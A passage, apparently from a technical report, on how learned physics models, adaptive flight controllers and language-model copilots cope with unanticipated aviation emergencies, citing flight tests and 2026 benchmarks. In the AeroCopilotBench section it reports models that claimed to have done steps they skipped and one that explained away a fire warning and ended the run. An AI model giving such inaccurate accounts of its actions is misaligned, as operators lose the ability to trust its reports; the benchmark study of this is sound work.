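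The adapted models still had weaknesses. Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60°, only one usually produced a realistic swing, and two left the lamp motionless in the air. In some of the others the swing grew by itself, which a Hamiltonian structure would have prevented. A version of the best model also trained on rocking furniture reproduced less than a third of the speed a block loses when it hits the floor. The impact lasts only an instant, so little of any video shows it.

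An exact equation can predict less accurately than a learned model if it is given a wrong measurement. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, the equation's error was 11.5 mm with the correct length but between 175 and 214 mm with a wrong one. The best video model had an error of about 39 mm because it took the length from the picture.

### Reading the scene and applying the law

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated measuring from predicting in *The Flip Test*. They made 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, one picture shows a box that sits a few millimetres too far over the edge of a table and will fall, while in the other the box will stay. A model had to get both pictures in a pair right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

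The best of 11 video models scored 18.3%. Most often, a model showed the same outcome for both pictures. Scores were low partly because the marking counted unclear videos as wrong, but other tests gave the same impression. The models changed their prediction about as often after a harmless shift as after one that mattered.

A model that answered in words got 87.3% of the pairs of realistic pictures right, against 31.3% for the best video model. When it could write programs to measure the picture, it reached 93.3%. Adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 predictions. Luo and colleagues conclude that the video models fail mainly at reading the state of the scene. But the researchers chose tasks in which one measurement, such as how far the box sticks out, decides the outcome. A simulator would probably help more when several processes interact.

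The results vary just as much between kinds of physics. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measured 1,280 generated videos of 40 simple experiments, and the best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 on water finding the same level in connected vessels. On free fall they averaged 26.61, and up to 15 of those points were for visual consistency. All eight got zero for the physics of a stone frozen into floating ice, which melts and releases it. The water level should drop, because the stone pushes aside less water after it sinks than it did when the ice held it up.

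Other tests from 2026 also showed that these models are unreliable outside simple, familiar events. In *Apple-π* (2026), they generally did worse when the result of one physical law became the starting point for another, as when a falling object hits something and moves off. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) found that they struggled with unconventional uses of objects even when the prompt described what should happen. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one physical concept at a time and found no model consistent enough to generate reliable real-world interactions. The survey *World Models* (2026) attributes this unreliability to training, which teaches models patterns that correlate with physics but doesn't enforce physical laws.

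### An engine model without ash

Even an engine model that enforced every physical law it contained could fail in an ash cloud. Mass and energy are still conserved there, but the model may not include the process by which ash affects the engine.

For example, when gas passes between the first vanes of a turbine at the speed of sound, the flow follows

m = k × A × p / √T

where m is the mass of gas per second, A is the open area between the vanes, p and T are the pressure and absolute temperature of the gas in front of them, and k is a constant. In clean air A hardly changes, so developers could reasonably treat it as fixed.

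Melted ash that hardens on the vanes reduces the area A. If it blocks 13% of the area while the flow and temperature stay the same, the pressure has to rise to 1/0.87, or about 1.15, times its former value. If the compressor can push against at most 15% more pressure than usual, the engine is then about to surge. A model with a fixed A predicts no change, even though it conserves mass and energy, because it describes an engine with clean vanes.

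None of the four methods would fix this by itself. A penalty would push the network towards the equation with the wrong A. A learned correction would have almost nothing to correct in recordings of clean flights, and no input for the amount of ash.

The model could still help detect the problem, because its prediction error can serve as an alarm. A mismatch between one predicted pressure and its measured value also roughly indicates where the problem is, which most general detectors of unfamiliar inputs can't do.

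The developers could also let the program estimate A during the flight from the other quantities. The program would then detect that the opening was shrinking, though not why, and could calculate that less fuel would lower the pressure and delay the surge. This is an exception to the argument that a model needs the missing process, because here it needs only the effect. But someone has to decide beforehand that A may change. The program would also have no information that cooling the engine stops more glass from forming, or that the air is clean lower down.

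### Safe actions without a diagnosis

As with the height of the pendulum behind its peg, some questions have answers that don't depend on the missing process. On Flight 009, one of these was what would happen to an aircraft without thrust whose autopilot was still holding its altitude. Pilots and engineers can express an aircraft's energy as a height:

E = h + v² / (2g)

where h is its altitude and v its speed through the air. At 222 metres a second, the second term is worth about 2,500 metres of height. This total changes at the rate

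dE/dt = v × (thrust − drag) / weight

Without thrust, an aircraft's total energy can only fall. If drag is one fifteenth of the weight, which matches the 747's glide of 15 feet forward for each foot down, an aircraft that holds its altitude loses about 0.65 metres per second of speed every second. After a minute it has lost 39 metres per second, more than a sixth of its speed. A program with this equation could work out that the aircraft must lower its nose and estimate how far it would glide. Both calculations would be the same whether ash, ice or an empty tank had stopped the engines.

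The crew could not have used the same equation to decide whether to keep trying to restart the engines, or to work out that flying back up into the glow was a bad idea. Those decisions depended on knowing the cause, or at least on noticing, as Moody did, the link between the glow and the engine trouble.

It also depends on measurements and on the state of the aircraft. The Air France crew had lost reliable airspeed readings, so a program would have had to estimate v another way. Ice or damage can increase drag, which is one reason to build controllers that adapt to a changed aircraft. On United 232, the pilots had thrust and height but no working control surfaces. They could have used an energy calculation to estimate how far they might get, but it would not have helped them steer.

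General laws are therefore most useful when many actions are safe. At 37,000 feet, a rough estimate of how far the aircraft can glide is enough to choose a direction, but near the ground a small error in estimating drag may determine whether it reaches the runway.

### Proposing the missing process

One reply is that this argument applies only to models with a fixed list of processes. It would not apply to a program that could suggest that something is melting onto the vanes, add that process to its engine model and calculate the consequences.

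Some evidence suggests that programs can do parts of this. Vafa and colleagues mention work from 2023 in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity from orbits. Liu and colleagues describe a line of "AI physicist" programs that have found formulas for known laws in data. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, a program built a simulation of the scene in a picture and ran it, usually without trouble.

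The task may also be easier than discovering new physics, since engineers in 1982 already knew the separate facts about melting rock and hot engines. A large collection of training texts probably covers both.

But a model trained on text about a law won't necessarily apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without identifying it as a force. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor, although their training data surely covered Newton's law of gravity. The test was small and used models from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

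The AI physicists were specially designed programs that succeeded on highly controlled problems. Liu and colleagues point out that even in their own experiment, they had to know they were looking for a force. They add that getting clean laws out of a general network remains an open problem. All these programs also had plenty of data on the process they were studying, but an emergency is a single event that several explanations may fit. If four engines stop, for example, the cause could be volcanic ash or contaminated fuel.

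Time is also short. The program that built simulations for Luo and colleagues needed roughly ten minutes per picture, and the engines of Flight 009 were out for about 13 minutes. Faster computers will shorten the wait, but they won't supply the missing observations. A program could look for evidence that distinguishes between the explanations, such as the glow, which contaminated fuel would not cause. But it would need a sensor to detect the glow and a way to recognize that it was relevant.

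A wrong proposal could be worse than none if the program acted on it with confidence. If the program decided that the engines were only short of power, it might open the throttles, which is harmful in ash. A more careful program could fall back on reducing thrust and leaving the area. The aircraft would lose some height, and the energy equation gives an estimate of how much it can spare.

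## Flight tests of controllers that adapt to damage and changed conditions

An engine program that tracks the shrinking gap between turbine vanes responds to an effect of ash without identifying the ash. Adaptive control applies the same idea to an aircraft's motion. The controller compares how the aircraft moves with how it should move, and changes its own settings in flight to reduce the difference.

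### A simple update rule

Engineers call the description of how the aircraft should move the reference model. If the pilot asks for a roll of 10 degrees a second, it might specify a smooth rise to that rate. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the aircraft should reach the requested rate, r, at once. The controller sets the angle u of the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft, to

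u = k × r

A healthy aircraft rolls at 2 degrees a second for each degree of aileron, so k = 0.5 gives exactly the requested rate. At regular intervals the controller measures the error e, which is the requested rate minus the actual one, and updates k:

new k = old k + γ × e × r

The number γ (gamma) determines how fast the controller adapts. Suppose γ is 0.005, the pilot asks for 10 degrees a second, and the ailerons suddenly lose half their effect.

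| Updates since the damage | k | Aileron angle | Roll per second | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5° | 5° | 5° |
| 1 | 0.75 | 7.5° | 7.5° | 2.5° |
| 2 | 0.875 | 8.75° | 8.75° | 1.25° |
| 3 | 0.94 | 9.4° | 9.4° | 0.6° |

The controller ends up with the same k whether ice, a weak actuator or a missing piece of aileron caused the loss. It needs a manoeuvre to learn from, because in straight flight r is zero and k does not change.

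### Why stability proofs need limits

Each update multiplies the error by 1 − γ × b × r², where b is the roll rate that each degree of aileron produces. The error shrinks only if γ × b × r² is between 0 and 2, which here means b must be between 0 and 4. If damage reversed the ailerons' effect, so that b became −1, each correction would go the wrong way and increase the error by half.

A large request can also keep the roll rate from settling. At 20 degrees a second, the damaged aircraft's error would be repeatedly multiplied by −1, so the aircraft would roll alternately too slowly and too fast. If b fell to 0.4, a roll of 10 degrees a second would take 25 degrees of aileron. If the ailerons could move only 20 degrees, no value of k would be enough, and k would keep rising.

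For real controllers, engineers usually try to construct a Lyapunov proof, which requires a quantity, comparable to energy, that adaptation cannot increase except within a small margin. The proof relies on assumptions about, for example, the direction of each control's effect and the maximum size of any unmodelled force. It covers faults that nobody listed if their effects satisfy those assumptions, but no one can guarantee that an unanticipated fault will.

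### Landing with engine thrust alone

United 232 had no working control surfaces left. In the early 1990s, engineers at NASA's Dryden centre began to study whether a computer could steer an aircraft in that condition with its engines, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files*. Their system, Propulsion-Controlled Aircraft, followed fixed rules and did not adapt its settings, but it automated a technique that crews had previously had to improvise.

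Burcham, Maine and colleagues (1996), in *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System*, explain how engine thrust alone controlled an MD-11, a three-engined airliner. More thrust on the left wing makes the aircraft slip sideways, and the shape of the wings turns the slip into a roll to the right. The wing engines hang below the aircraft's centre of gravity, so more thrust on both sides raises the nose.

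Doing this by hand is hard because the engines respond about a second late and the aircraft tends to rise and fall in long, slow waves. NASA test pilot Gordon Fullerton found that a safe manual landing in an F-15 fighter was unlikely, Ed Kolano reported for FlightGlobal. With the automatic system, the F-15 landed safely in April 1993.

On the MD-11, the pilot selected a direction and a descent angle with the ordinary autopilot knobs, and the computer adjusted the wing engines until the sensors showed that the aircraft was following both. During the first landing, in August 1995, the aircraft was sinking faster and faster at 30 feet, so the safety pilot briefly used the elevator, the tail surface that raises the nose. The second landing needed no help from the safety pilot, although rising warm air had tilted the aircraft by 9 degrees at 100 feet.

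Steering was so sluggish that in turbulence pilots took three or four approaches to learn to line up with the runway, and a crew in a real emergency might get only one. The engineers therefore connected the system to the runway's radio beams, and it made two landings with nobody touching the controls, both in nearly ideal weather. In the one Burcham and colleagues describe in detail, the aircraft touched down a foot from the centreline.

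Before the landings, the crews set the flaps and tail for a normal approach speed and then let go of the controls. A crew that lost its hydraulics in cruise could not set the flaps and tail this way. In tests at altitude, the engineers switched off all three hydraulic systems. The speed changed by about as much as the simulator had predicted, but in the opposite direction. The controller still held the descent angle well because it responded to the aircraft's actual motion.

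Crews have occasionally landed damaged aircraft by hand. The pilots of a DHL Airbus A300 landed using only the throttles after their aircraft was hit, but Aviation Today (2004) calls them lucky because they had daylight, clear weather and one of the airliners that respond best to thrust.

### A neural network on an F-15

NASA also tested whether a neural network could help a pilot fly a damaged aircraft. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe flights that began in 2006 with a heavily modified F-15. A reference model turned the pilot's stick movements into a desired rotation, an ordinary controller corrected deviations from that rotation, and the network added a further correction.

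This network was much simpler than a modern one. To limit the number of weights, the engineers had left out the products between inputs, so its output was just a weighted sum. It learned during the flight, by a rule similar to the one for k:

rate of change of weights = −G × (Z × B + L × |Z| × W)

Here B stands for the inputs, W for their weights and Z for a learning signal calculated from the error. G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L keeps the weights from growing too large.

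Software simulated two kinds of damage. One reduced the aircraft's stability by changing how the small wings near its nose moved, and the network clearly helped. The other froze one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A command to raise the nose then had half its normal effect and also rolled the aircraft. Pilots rated how well they could hold formation on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

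| Controller with one tail surface frozen | Average rating | Largest roll-rate error in a banking test |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 4 | about 14° per second |
| First network | 5 | about the same or worse |
| Redesigned network | 3 | 7° per second |

The first network made matters worse because of a feedback loop. Signals between the network and the flight computer took 50 to 60 milliseconds, so every stick movement caused an error that no adaptation could remove. One of the network's inputs came from the same error as its learning signal, so the weight on that input grew quickly and mostly in one direction. The larger weight made the controller overreact, which caused the aircraft to oscillate and added to the error. The pilot's corrections fell out of phase with the aircraft's motion and made the oscillation worse.

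The network also had dead zones, which stopped it from learning while errors were small. The engineers had set these 20% above the errors of a healthy aircraft in the simulator, but some were too wide for a damaged one. In the redesign, they removed the troublesome input, simplified the dead zones, shrank unneeded weights and slowed learning during large manoeuvres. In the aileron example, slowing learning would prevent the endless swing at 20 degrees a second.

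The ratings came from few flights, and Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more. The engineers had also already seen what went wrong with this particular fault before the redesign, so it is less clear how the redesign would have handled a different one.

### Aircraft that lost part of a wing

DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid for tests in which parts of an aircraft physically came off. Its contractor, Rockwell Collins, flew a small, unmanned jet model of the F/A-18 fighter. Gavrilets (2008), in *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft*, reports that the model first ejected an aileron in April 2007. A year later it lost 41% of the right wing's "area moment" on one flight and 60% on another.

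Area moment normally means area multiplied by distance from the root, so the outer wing counts most. A rectangular wing that lost its outer 37% would lose 60% of its area moment. DARPA's announcement (2008) that the aircraft had lost most of the wing may therefore overstate the missing area, though the damage was severe.

One program tilted the whole aircraft to produce forces that the damaged wing could no longer provide, which restored control in about a second. A second program compared the aircraft with a reference model and adjusted the controller over the next minute or so, making its response 40% stronger. The typical roll error fell from 4.1 to 2.4 degrees.

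When the engineers briefly switched off the first program in flight, the aircraft banked to 90 degrees and lost height. This shows that the damaged aircraft did not remain flyable by itself. With the program back on, the aircraft stayed less than a metre to the side of its planned path for most of the final approach and landed automatically.

By the summer of 2010, the model had also landed with 80% of its right wing missing, according to Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins reaches new heights in UAV damage tolerance flight testing*. On another flight, it lost 60% of that wing, 30% of a rudder and 30% of a tail surface. McHale (2010) reports in *UAVs in damage tolerance flight tests from Rockwell Collins* that Rockwell Collins also had an unmanned aircraft fly aerobatics.

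A single landing at each level of damage is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed. In Gavrilets's simulations with varied wind and turbulence, the aircraft survived 90% of landings with 30% damage. The engineers also chose what would break off and when, so the tests show a wide tolerance of damage but don't sample the accidents that might happen.

### Learning about wind in advance

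Neither NASA's network nor DARPA's programs learned from a collection of past flights. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combined such learning with adaptation on a four-rotor drone weighing 2.6 kg. Their controller estimates the force of the wind as

force = φ(state of the drone) × a

Before the flight, a network learns φ (phi), a set of functions of the drone's speed, attitude and motor commands. During the flight the network stays fixed, and the controller updates only the coefficients a, which weight those functions for the current wind. To keep information about the wind out of φ, the researchers trained a second network to predict the wind from φ and penalised φ whenever the prediction was accurate.

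The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 metres a second. The drone then flew figures of eight in a wind tunnel, in winds of up to 12.1 metres a second. The table gives the average distance from the planned path in centimetres. INDI, the conventional adaptive method, estimates the unexpected force directly from the drone's motion.

| Wind (m/s) | Non-adaptive controller | INDI | Neural-Fly, trained on another drone | Neural-Fly |
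|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Varying from 6.1 to 10.9 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind, including those beyond its training data. But its lead over INDI shrank from 37% at 4.2 metres a second to 14% at 12.1, possibly because the learned functions fit less well outside that data. The drone still flew accurately because the feedback corrected much of their error.

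The version trained on a different, lighter drone did nearly as well, so φ seems to capture something general about how such drones behave in wind. Outdoors, in breezes of up to about 5 metres a second, the average error was 7.5 cm. All these tests varied the strength of a force for which the controller already had adjustable coefficients. None of them involved a broken rotor, which would be a different kind of change.

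### Flights and simulations from 2025 and 2026

Some recent learned controllers have flown, mostly on undamaged vehicles. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a controller trained by trial and error in a simulator steered a real drone towards a target. Early flights went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the controller or the camera system was at fault. They then replaced the camera's target with a virtual one, and in 14 attempts the controller behaved much as it had in simulation.

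In the simulator every attempt ended at the target, so the developers had never trained the controller for what to do after reaching it. The real drone flew on through the target, and in three of the six attempts on a stationary target, the controller then put the drone into an aggressive manoeuvre to find the target again.

In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite in orbit without human help (AFRL, 2026). The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has flown Proteus, a drone with wings that change shape. Its software can compare the air pressure over the wing with the expected pattern and flag local disturbances. According to Aerospace Testing International, the first flights mainly showed that the aircraft was airworthy and its systems worked together.

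Flights with real damage have mostly tested other kinds of controller. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) reports 120 hovering flights of a small drone with up to 55% of one propeller damaged. A second drone with different control software could no longer be hovered by hand at 30% damage, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to the software. One exception is a 2013 flight test of a neural-network controller on a drone with part of its wing missing, cited in *Robust Adaptive Sliding-Mode Control for Damaged Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2026).

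The more dramatic recoveries were in simulators. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials of a learned spin-recovery controller with a conventional safety layer. In *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experts judged a learned controller for a jet trainer better than classical methods at recovering from dangerous orientations. The experts worked for the aircraft's manufacturer, which also supplied the simulator.

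These controllers also differ in how much information they need about a fault. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that another program reports which surface has stuck and at what angle. The method in *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) is closer to what an unanticipated fault would require, because it monitors its own prediction error instead. After a rudder jams, the error passes a threshold, and the controller relearns the effect of each surface and uses the working ones to compensate.

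### Decisions that adaptation leaves open

An adaptive controller makes an aircraft follow commands more closely, even when the commands are wrong. On Flight 009, Moody had to cancel the autopilot's command to hold altitude. An adaptive controller would only have followed that command more accurately.

Adaptation could even do harm in ash. As the engines weakened, an automatic throttle with a rule like the one for k would measure too little thrust and open the throttles further, which would melt more ash. No error in the quantities it measures would prompt such a controller to leave the cloud, wait for an engine to cool or try another restart. Someone has to make those decisions, or engineers have to write a separate program for them.

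Researchers have automated the choice of where to land more directly than any other decision. In *Multi-level Adaptation for Automatic Landing with Engine Failure under Turbulent Weather*, Gu and Jafarnejadsani (2022) took inspiration from US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 that Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after it lost both engines to bird strikes.

Their program detects an engine failure from the engine's speed and the aircraft's acceleration. It then uses a simplified model to simulate a glide to each of several possible landing sites, and rejects any site where the glide would break a limit on speed, attitude or rotation. It selects one of the remaining sites, flies there, circles down to lose any excess height and makes the approach.

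Wind can considerably change the choice of landing site. From a height of 1,000 metres, an aircraft that glides 10 metres forward for each metre down can cover 10 km in still air. At an airspeed of 30 metres a second into a headwind of 6 metres a second, it covers only about 8 km over the ground, so it can't reach a site 9 km away.

The program landed successfully from many starting positions and in turbulence without retuning, but unlike Garmin Autoland, it did so only in a simulator. It chooses its landing site from a supplied list of coordinates, such as airports and empty land, so it could select a river only if the river were on the list. It also assumes the engine will not restart, whereas the best plan on Flight 009 depended on whether the engines might.

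### Why certification is hard

Burken and colleagues write that research on adaptive control began in the early 1950s and declined after the crash of an X-15, an experimental rocket plane.

A regulator can test an ordinary controller knowing that the same program will run in flight. But an adaptive controller's settings at landing depend on what happened earlier in the flight, so testers can try only a few of the possible versions. Testing the F-15's network alone could also have missed the oscillations, because they came from the network, the delay and the pilot acting together.

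The F-15's method came with a stability proof, which guaranteed that errors and weights would stay within some limit, but an error within that limit can still make an aircraft unpleasant or dangerous to fly. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists unpredictable behaviour in unexpected faults among the project's lessons. NASA responded in 2009 with a new project that aimed for adaptive controllers that were easier to understand and could be verified more thoroughly.

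One approach is to restrict how much the controller can adapt. The F-15's engineers capped the network's weights, although a tight cap also limits how much damage the network can correct for. Neural-Fly adapts only a few coefficients and limits how sharply the fixed network's output can change with its input. These restrictions allowed O'Connell and colleagues to prove that errors shrink exponentially towards a small remaining level that depends on how well the learned functions fit.

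Another approach, runtime assurance, keeps a simple, verified controller ready to take over. Gu and Jafarnejadsani use this approach, and their low-level controller has guaranteed safety margins for disturbances up to a preset size. Larger disturbances may push the control surfaces to their stops and make the aircraft unsafe. Their program therefore also limits how steeply the aircraft may bank or pitch, and it looks for a landing site within reach if the planned flight is no longer possible.

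## Language and reasoning models in emergencies and unfamiliar tasks

An adaptive controller follows commands more accurately, but it doesn't decide when to leave an ash cloud or whether to try restarting an engine again. A large language model might be able to make those decisions, because people have written about them. Its training texts very probably include engine manuals, accident reports and geology textbooks. It could combine information from them in an emergency nobody has met before, even if it was never trained to operate an aircraft's controls.

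A language model only produces text, so developers connect it to a machine through a program called a harness. The harness sends the model a description of the situation, and the model replies with a command in a fixed format, such as one that switches on a fuel pump. The harness carries out the command and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats. A reasoning model also writes intermediate steps before it replies, so it can compare explanations or drop a plan that has failed.

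### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as copilots in two simulated light aircraft, a single-engined Cessna 172S and a twin-engined Piper Seminole. In the scenario, a captain flew the aircraft while the model operated the fuel, electrical and other systems. The 73 tasks were variations on 12 emergencies from the aircraft's handbooks, such as engine failures, fires and landing gear that would not come down.

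The models did not have the handbook procedures, so they had to rely on what they already knew and on the instruments. They could not see some facts, such as whether a fire was still burning, and could change them only by operating the right controls. A run counted as a success if it reached every goal in the handbook procedure and broke none of the safety rules. Each model tried each task three times. The table shows the five best models and the worst.

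| Model | Safe and complete runs | Tasks completed three times out of three | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 72.6% chance of success on every task, it would have completed 38% of the tasks (0.726³) three times in a row. It did better because its failures were concentrated in certain emergencies. It succeeded in 97% of runs when one of the Piper's engines failed in flight, but in only 8% when an engine caught fire.

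The scoring requires correct procedure as well as survival, so a model could put out a fire and still fail because it left the cabin heating off. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved all the goals classed as critical in at least 97% of its runs. Across all the models, two thirds of failed runs met every critical goal but left something else undone.

### An electrical fire that kept burning

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to deal with an electrical fire in the Cessna. It switched off the main power, closed the vents, used the fire extinguisher and turned off most of the other equipment. But it left the standby battery armed because that was the normal setting, and the simulated fire could not go out until that battery was off.

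The model read the warning panel five more times, and each time the panel showed an electrical fire. In its written reasoning, the model explained the warning away by suggesting that it "might just stay lit until we reset things". It then opened the vents, turned the power back on and ended the run with the warning still showing. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded with this emergency, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 47% of its runs.

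Yuan and colleagues reviewed all 557 failed runs by four of the models and found six types of failure:

- The model left out a step that it had carried out in another run of the same emergency, and gave no reason (54.4% of failed runs).
- It gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the handbook (39.1%).
- It never carried out or mentioned a required step in any run of that emergency.
- It acted against an instrument reading, for example by finishing while a fire warning was on.
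- It announced a step and then skipped it, or claimed to have done something it had not done.
- It misread the instruments or the instructions.

A checklist would probably prevent many of the unexplained omissions. Stronger models also made fewer of them. Among these four models, the weakest made 526 errors without a visible reason and the strongest made 114. But the number of errors with a visible reason hardly depended on the model's overall score and stayed between 117 and 164.

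Several models reasoned their way to the same errors. They opened the cabin vents to clear smoke while the fire was still burning. They also closed the cooling flap on a burning engine to starve the fire of oxygen, although the procedure in the Piper's handbook is to open it. Both ideas are plausible in general but wrong for these aircraft. On the 20 tasks from emergencies where such errors were common, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of runs. It succeeded in 80% of runs on 20 other tasks that were about equally hard for the weakest models.

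These errors matter in unanticipated emergencies because there is no handbook to check a plausible idea against. The KLM crew's full-power climb in 1989 was based on such an idea. Only the aircraft's response can show that the idea is wrong, and in the electrical fire the model discounted that response.

Knowing about aviation was not enough to succeed in the cockpit runs either. Six of the models also answered 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions and got between 74% and 89% right. Qwen3.5-397B did about as well on these questions as DeepSeek V4 Pro but succeeded in less than half as many cockpit runs.

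### How far the cockpit results go

All 12 emergencies are known ones, some of them rare, and come from published handbooks that may have been in the models' training data, so a model could succeed by recalling the procedure. The simulation changes only when the model operates a control, so a fire does not spread while the model writes its reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues report no results for human pilots. Pilots without a checklist might also skip steps, so we can't tell whether they would do better or worse than 72.6%.

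Leaving the flying to a captain also removes a task that language models do badly. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 41 language models could predict the next moment of real flights from recorded data. In a closer comparison, a specialised forecasting program had an average error of 7.0 on a combined measure, compared with 11.3 to 13.6 for six language-model setups. The language models were worst in climb and approach, when several things change at once. Newer models may do better, since this comparison used GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. A sensible design would still leave second-by-second control to an ordinary or adaptive controller and use the language model to choose among plans.

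### Games without instructions

The emergencies in AeroCopilotBench already have written solutions. By contrast, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in machine reasoning, tried to make each puzzle game in ARC-AGI-3 different from existing games and from the others in the set. It also left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

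The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the model used:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the model)²

A model that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Credit for beating the baseline is capped. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels, a model that completed only the first five at the human pace would get 15/21, or 71%. Reasoning does not count as an action, however long it takes. Official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps semi-private, and another 25 games are public.

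### How people did

The foundation tested 486 members of the public, who typically spent about seven minutes on each attempt at a game. It says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed every level of each game, usually out of ten who tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten participants completed one game, but only six of 12 completed another.

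The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect it. *momom2's Shortform* called the comparison between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measures to get a striking result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

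The critics are right that 100% is a misleading figure for an average person. But a harsh scoring formula can't explain the whole gap at launch, when the best model scored 0.50%.

Some of the human advantage may have come from seeing the games as pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) reproduced the logic of five of the public games as closely as possible using short strings of text. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models.

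### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. The next models from the big developers did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified the effect of a single action but inferred the wrong general rule from it.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that AI models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Pong or Breakout because of a loose visual resemblance, then wasted moves following the wrong rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out how to rotate and place objects, but then pursued the wrong target and tracked a progress bar that didn't exist.

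OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. With the second harness and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many.

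Astra kept notes on each game in a shorthand that it made up as it played. The notes listed the positions of objects, what each control did and the planned order of moves. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added others for combat and for moving guards. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen, a check that the DeepSeek run with the electrical fire lacked.

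### What the harness gap means

The standard harness gives models from every developer the same basic conditions. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol performed so badly with this harness and found two causes. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 screens. The model had to work out much of the game again at each move.

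With OpenAI's settings, the model keeps its earlier reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, a summary replaces the old parts. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
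| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did much better with the second harness and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. In these games, keeping earlier work evidently mattered more than reasoning for longer at each move. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

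The builders of an emergency system can choose how it stores its memory, so the higher score is a better guide to what a complete system can do. The lower score shows how easily a capable model can fail if it loses track of what it has tried. On Flight 009, Moody relied on remembering the first glow, and such a model might have lost that information.

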